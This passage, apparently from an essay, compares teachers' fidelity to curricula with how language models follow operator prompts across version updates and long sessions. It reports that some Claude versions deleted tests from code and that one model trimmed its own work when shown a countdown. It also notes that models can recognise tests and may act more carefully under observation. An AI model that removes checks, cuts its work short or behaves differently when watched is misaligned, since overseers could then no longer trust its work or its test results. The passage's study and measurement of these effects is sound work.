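| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3 8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B to Qwen 3.5 9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 52.6% to 52.3% |

After the move to GPT-5 Mini, one prompt performed much worse and the other somewhat better. An operator therefore can't rely on a newer model's general reputation, or even on another team's results on the same task, to predict whether a particular prompt will still work.

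Averages also hide changes in individual answers. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses "negative flip" for an answer that was right under the old version and is wrong under the new one. Yu and colleagues report a negative flip rate of 28.0 percent for the direct prompt when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, and 2.3 percent for the last Gemini update. They describe the 28.0 percent as a share of the older model's correct ratings, but that can't be right. GPT-4o Mini had about 58 percent of ratings correct, so losing 28 percent of those would lower accuracy by at most 16 percentage points, and it fell by about 21. The figures fit if 28 percent is a share of all ratings. In that case, nearly half of the ratings that had been correct became wrong after the update.

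Rating search results differs greatly from tutoring, but updates also change how models behave in other tasks. Programmers often put small tests beside the code being tested. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all removed such tests from Rust code, whereas Opus 4.6 kept all 28. In Python code, Claude Haiku 3 kept every test, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again.

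Better adherence can cause problems. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results, because those models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts, while the new one took them literally. An operator's prompt may have contained a badly written rule for a year without the operator noticing, because no model had followed it. Higher fidelity rarely seems to make results worse in schools, but it easily could with a prompt that nobody has tested under full adherence.

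New defaults have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises operators to reconsider instructions such as "be concise" because GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely than earlier models. An instruction that corrected a wordy model could make this one's replies too short. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that detailed instructions written for older models can worsen the new model's work.

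A product can also change while the model stays the same. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding agent, and later a bug made the software discard the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn. These changes and the length limits added in April looked to users like a broad decline. An operator who notices a difference therefore has to check the settings, the surrounding software and the prompt as well as the model version. A head teacher who sees a lesson go badly must consider a similar range of causes, but can ask the teacher what changed.

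### Fatigue, careers and local knowledge

A teacher may skip the last activity because it is Friday afternoon, or follow a programme closely because she hopes for promotion. Models have no careers, so predictions that depend on what a teacher stands to gain or lose don't apply to them.

Models do show something that looks like fatigue. Kutomanov describes a test in which models wrote 16,000-token answers that had to include certain content at certain points. They departed from the instructions noticeably after about 4,000 tokens, and more as the answer continued. Anthropic reports that in very long sessions, Claude Fable 5 occasionally trims its own work or suggests starting a new session. This happens most often when the software shows the model a countdown of its remaining space, and Anthropic advises operators to hide the countdown or add a line saying there is plenty of room.

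Covering the clock does not relieve a teacher's fatigue. Each new conversation with a model starts afresh, so an operator should expect the model to follow the system prompt less faithfully as a long session goes on, but not over a day or a term.

A teacher's local knowledge, such as which pupils have no quiet place to work and which parents will object to a book, is harder to replace. A model has only its training and what its prompt, memory and tools supply, and supplying the facts may not be enough. In the banking test that Tablan and colleagues used, leading models that had to search for the relevant policies succeeded about 25 percent of the time. When the prompt contained the policies, the best models still succeeded only about 40 percent of the time.

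Anthropic's guide recommends telling Claude Fable 5 why a task matters and who will use the result. A teacher in the same school would often know both already, so the operator of a homework helper probably has to write down more than a curriculum author does.

### Behaviour under observation

Teachers usually know when someone is observing them, and some prepare those lessons more carefully. This can raise a fidelity score, but only for things the teacher knows how to do. Mrs Oublier had good reason to show Cohen her best work when he watched her teach, but she still didn't hold the discussions that California's framework called for.

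Models can sometimes recognise a test from clues in the text, such as an oddly tidy scenario. Developers and outside researchers have reported that recent models can often distinguish tests from real use, and that some mention the possibility of a test in their written reasoning. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. The risk that it will seems greatest for rules about safety or honesty, where a model may have learned to be especially careful when tested, and smaller for a limit on reply length.

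Operators can avoid this by taking a sample of real conversations, with users' permission, and scoring them afterwards, so the scoring can't have affected the replies. Schools mostly can't do the same, because a school that filmed lessons secretly would lose its teachers' trust.

Tests can also mislead for reasons unrelated to whether a model recognizes them as tests. Anthropic's staff and tests at first failed to reproduce problems that users of its coding agent had reported. An unrelated internal experiment and a change in how the software displayed reasoning had made the bug harder to find, and the company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in research on agents, where researchers often write an agent's past experience by hand. When one step in which the agent checks its work was added to that history, the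 agents copied the check, which removed most of the harm from outdated experience. The classroom warning that observed performance may overstate everyday performance therefore applies to models too, partly for different reasons.

### Whether the comparison is still useful

Classrooms and models differ in so many ways that, when looking for remedies, it is largely right to set the comparison aside and study models directly. A remedy has to act on a cause, and coaching, for example, addresses a cause that is present in teachers but not in chatbots.

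A hypothesis only needs to suggest something worth measuring. Xu and colleagues compare their agents' behaviour with the Einstellung effect, in which people who have learned one way to solve a problem keep using it when a simpler one is available. They note that the behaviour is similar but don't claim that it has the same mechanism. Their experiment would have been just as informative if the agents had noticed the change and adapted.

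The same measures can also be used for teachers and models when their failures have different causes. A per-rule rate has the same meaning for a teacher's lessons and a model's replies, and Porter's index is calculated only from two sets of proportions. If both score badly on the same measure, the teacher may have run out of time, while the model's score may be due to an old habit. The score shows that there is a discrepancy to explain, but not what caused it.

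A harder objection is that engineers would have thought of these hypotheses without reading about schools. They discovered drift and overload largely by testing models. Classroom research may be more useful for possibilities that are easier to miss, such as a reader who agrees with every word of an instruction and still misunderstands it. Nobody has tested whether reading this research helps engineers. A simple experiment would be to give one of two groups of engineers a few classroom cases to read, then have both groups predict where a new prompt will fail. Transcripts from the finished product would show which group had predicted more of the failures.
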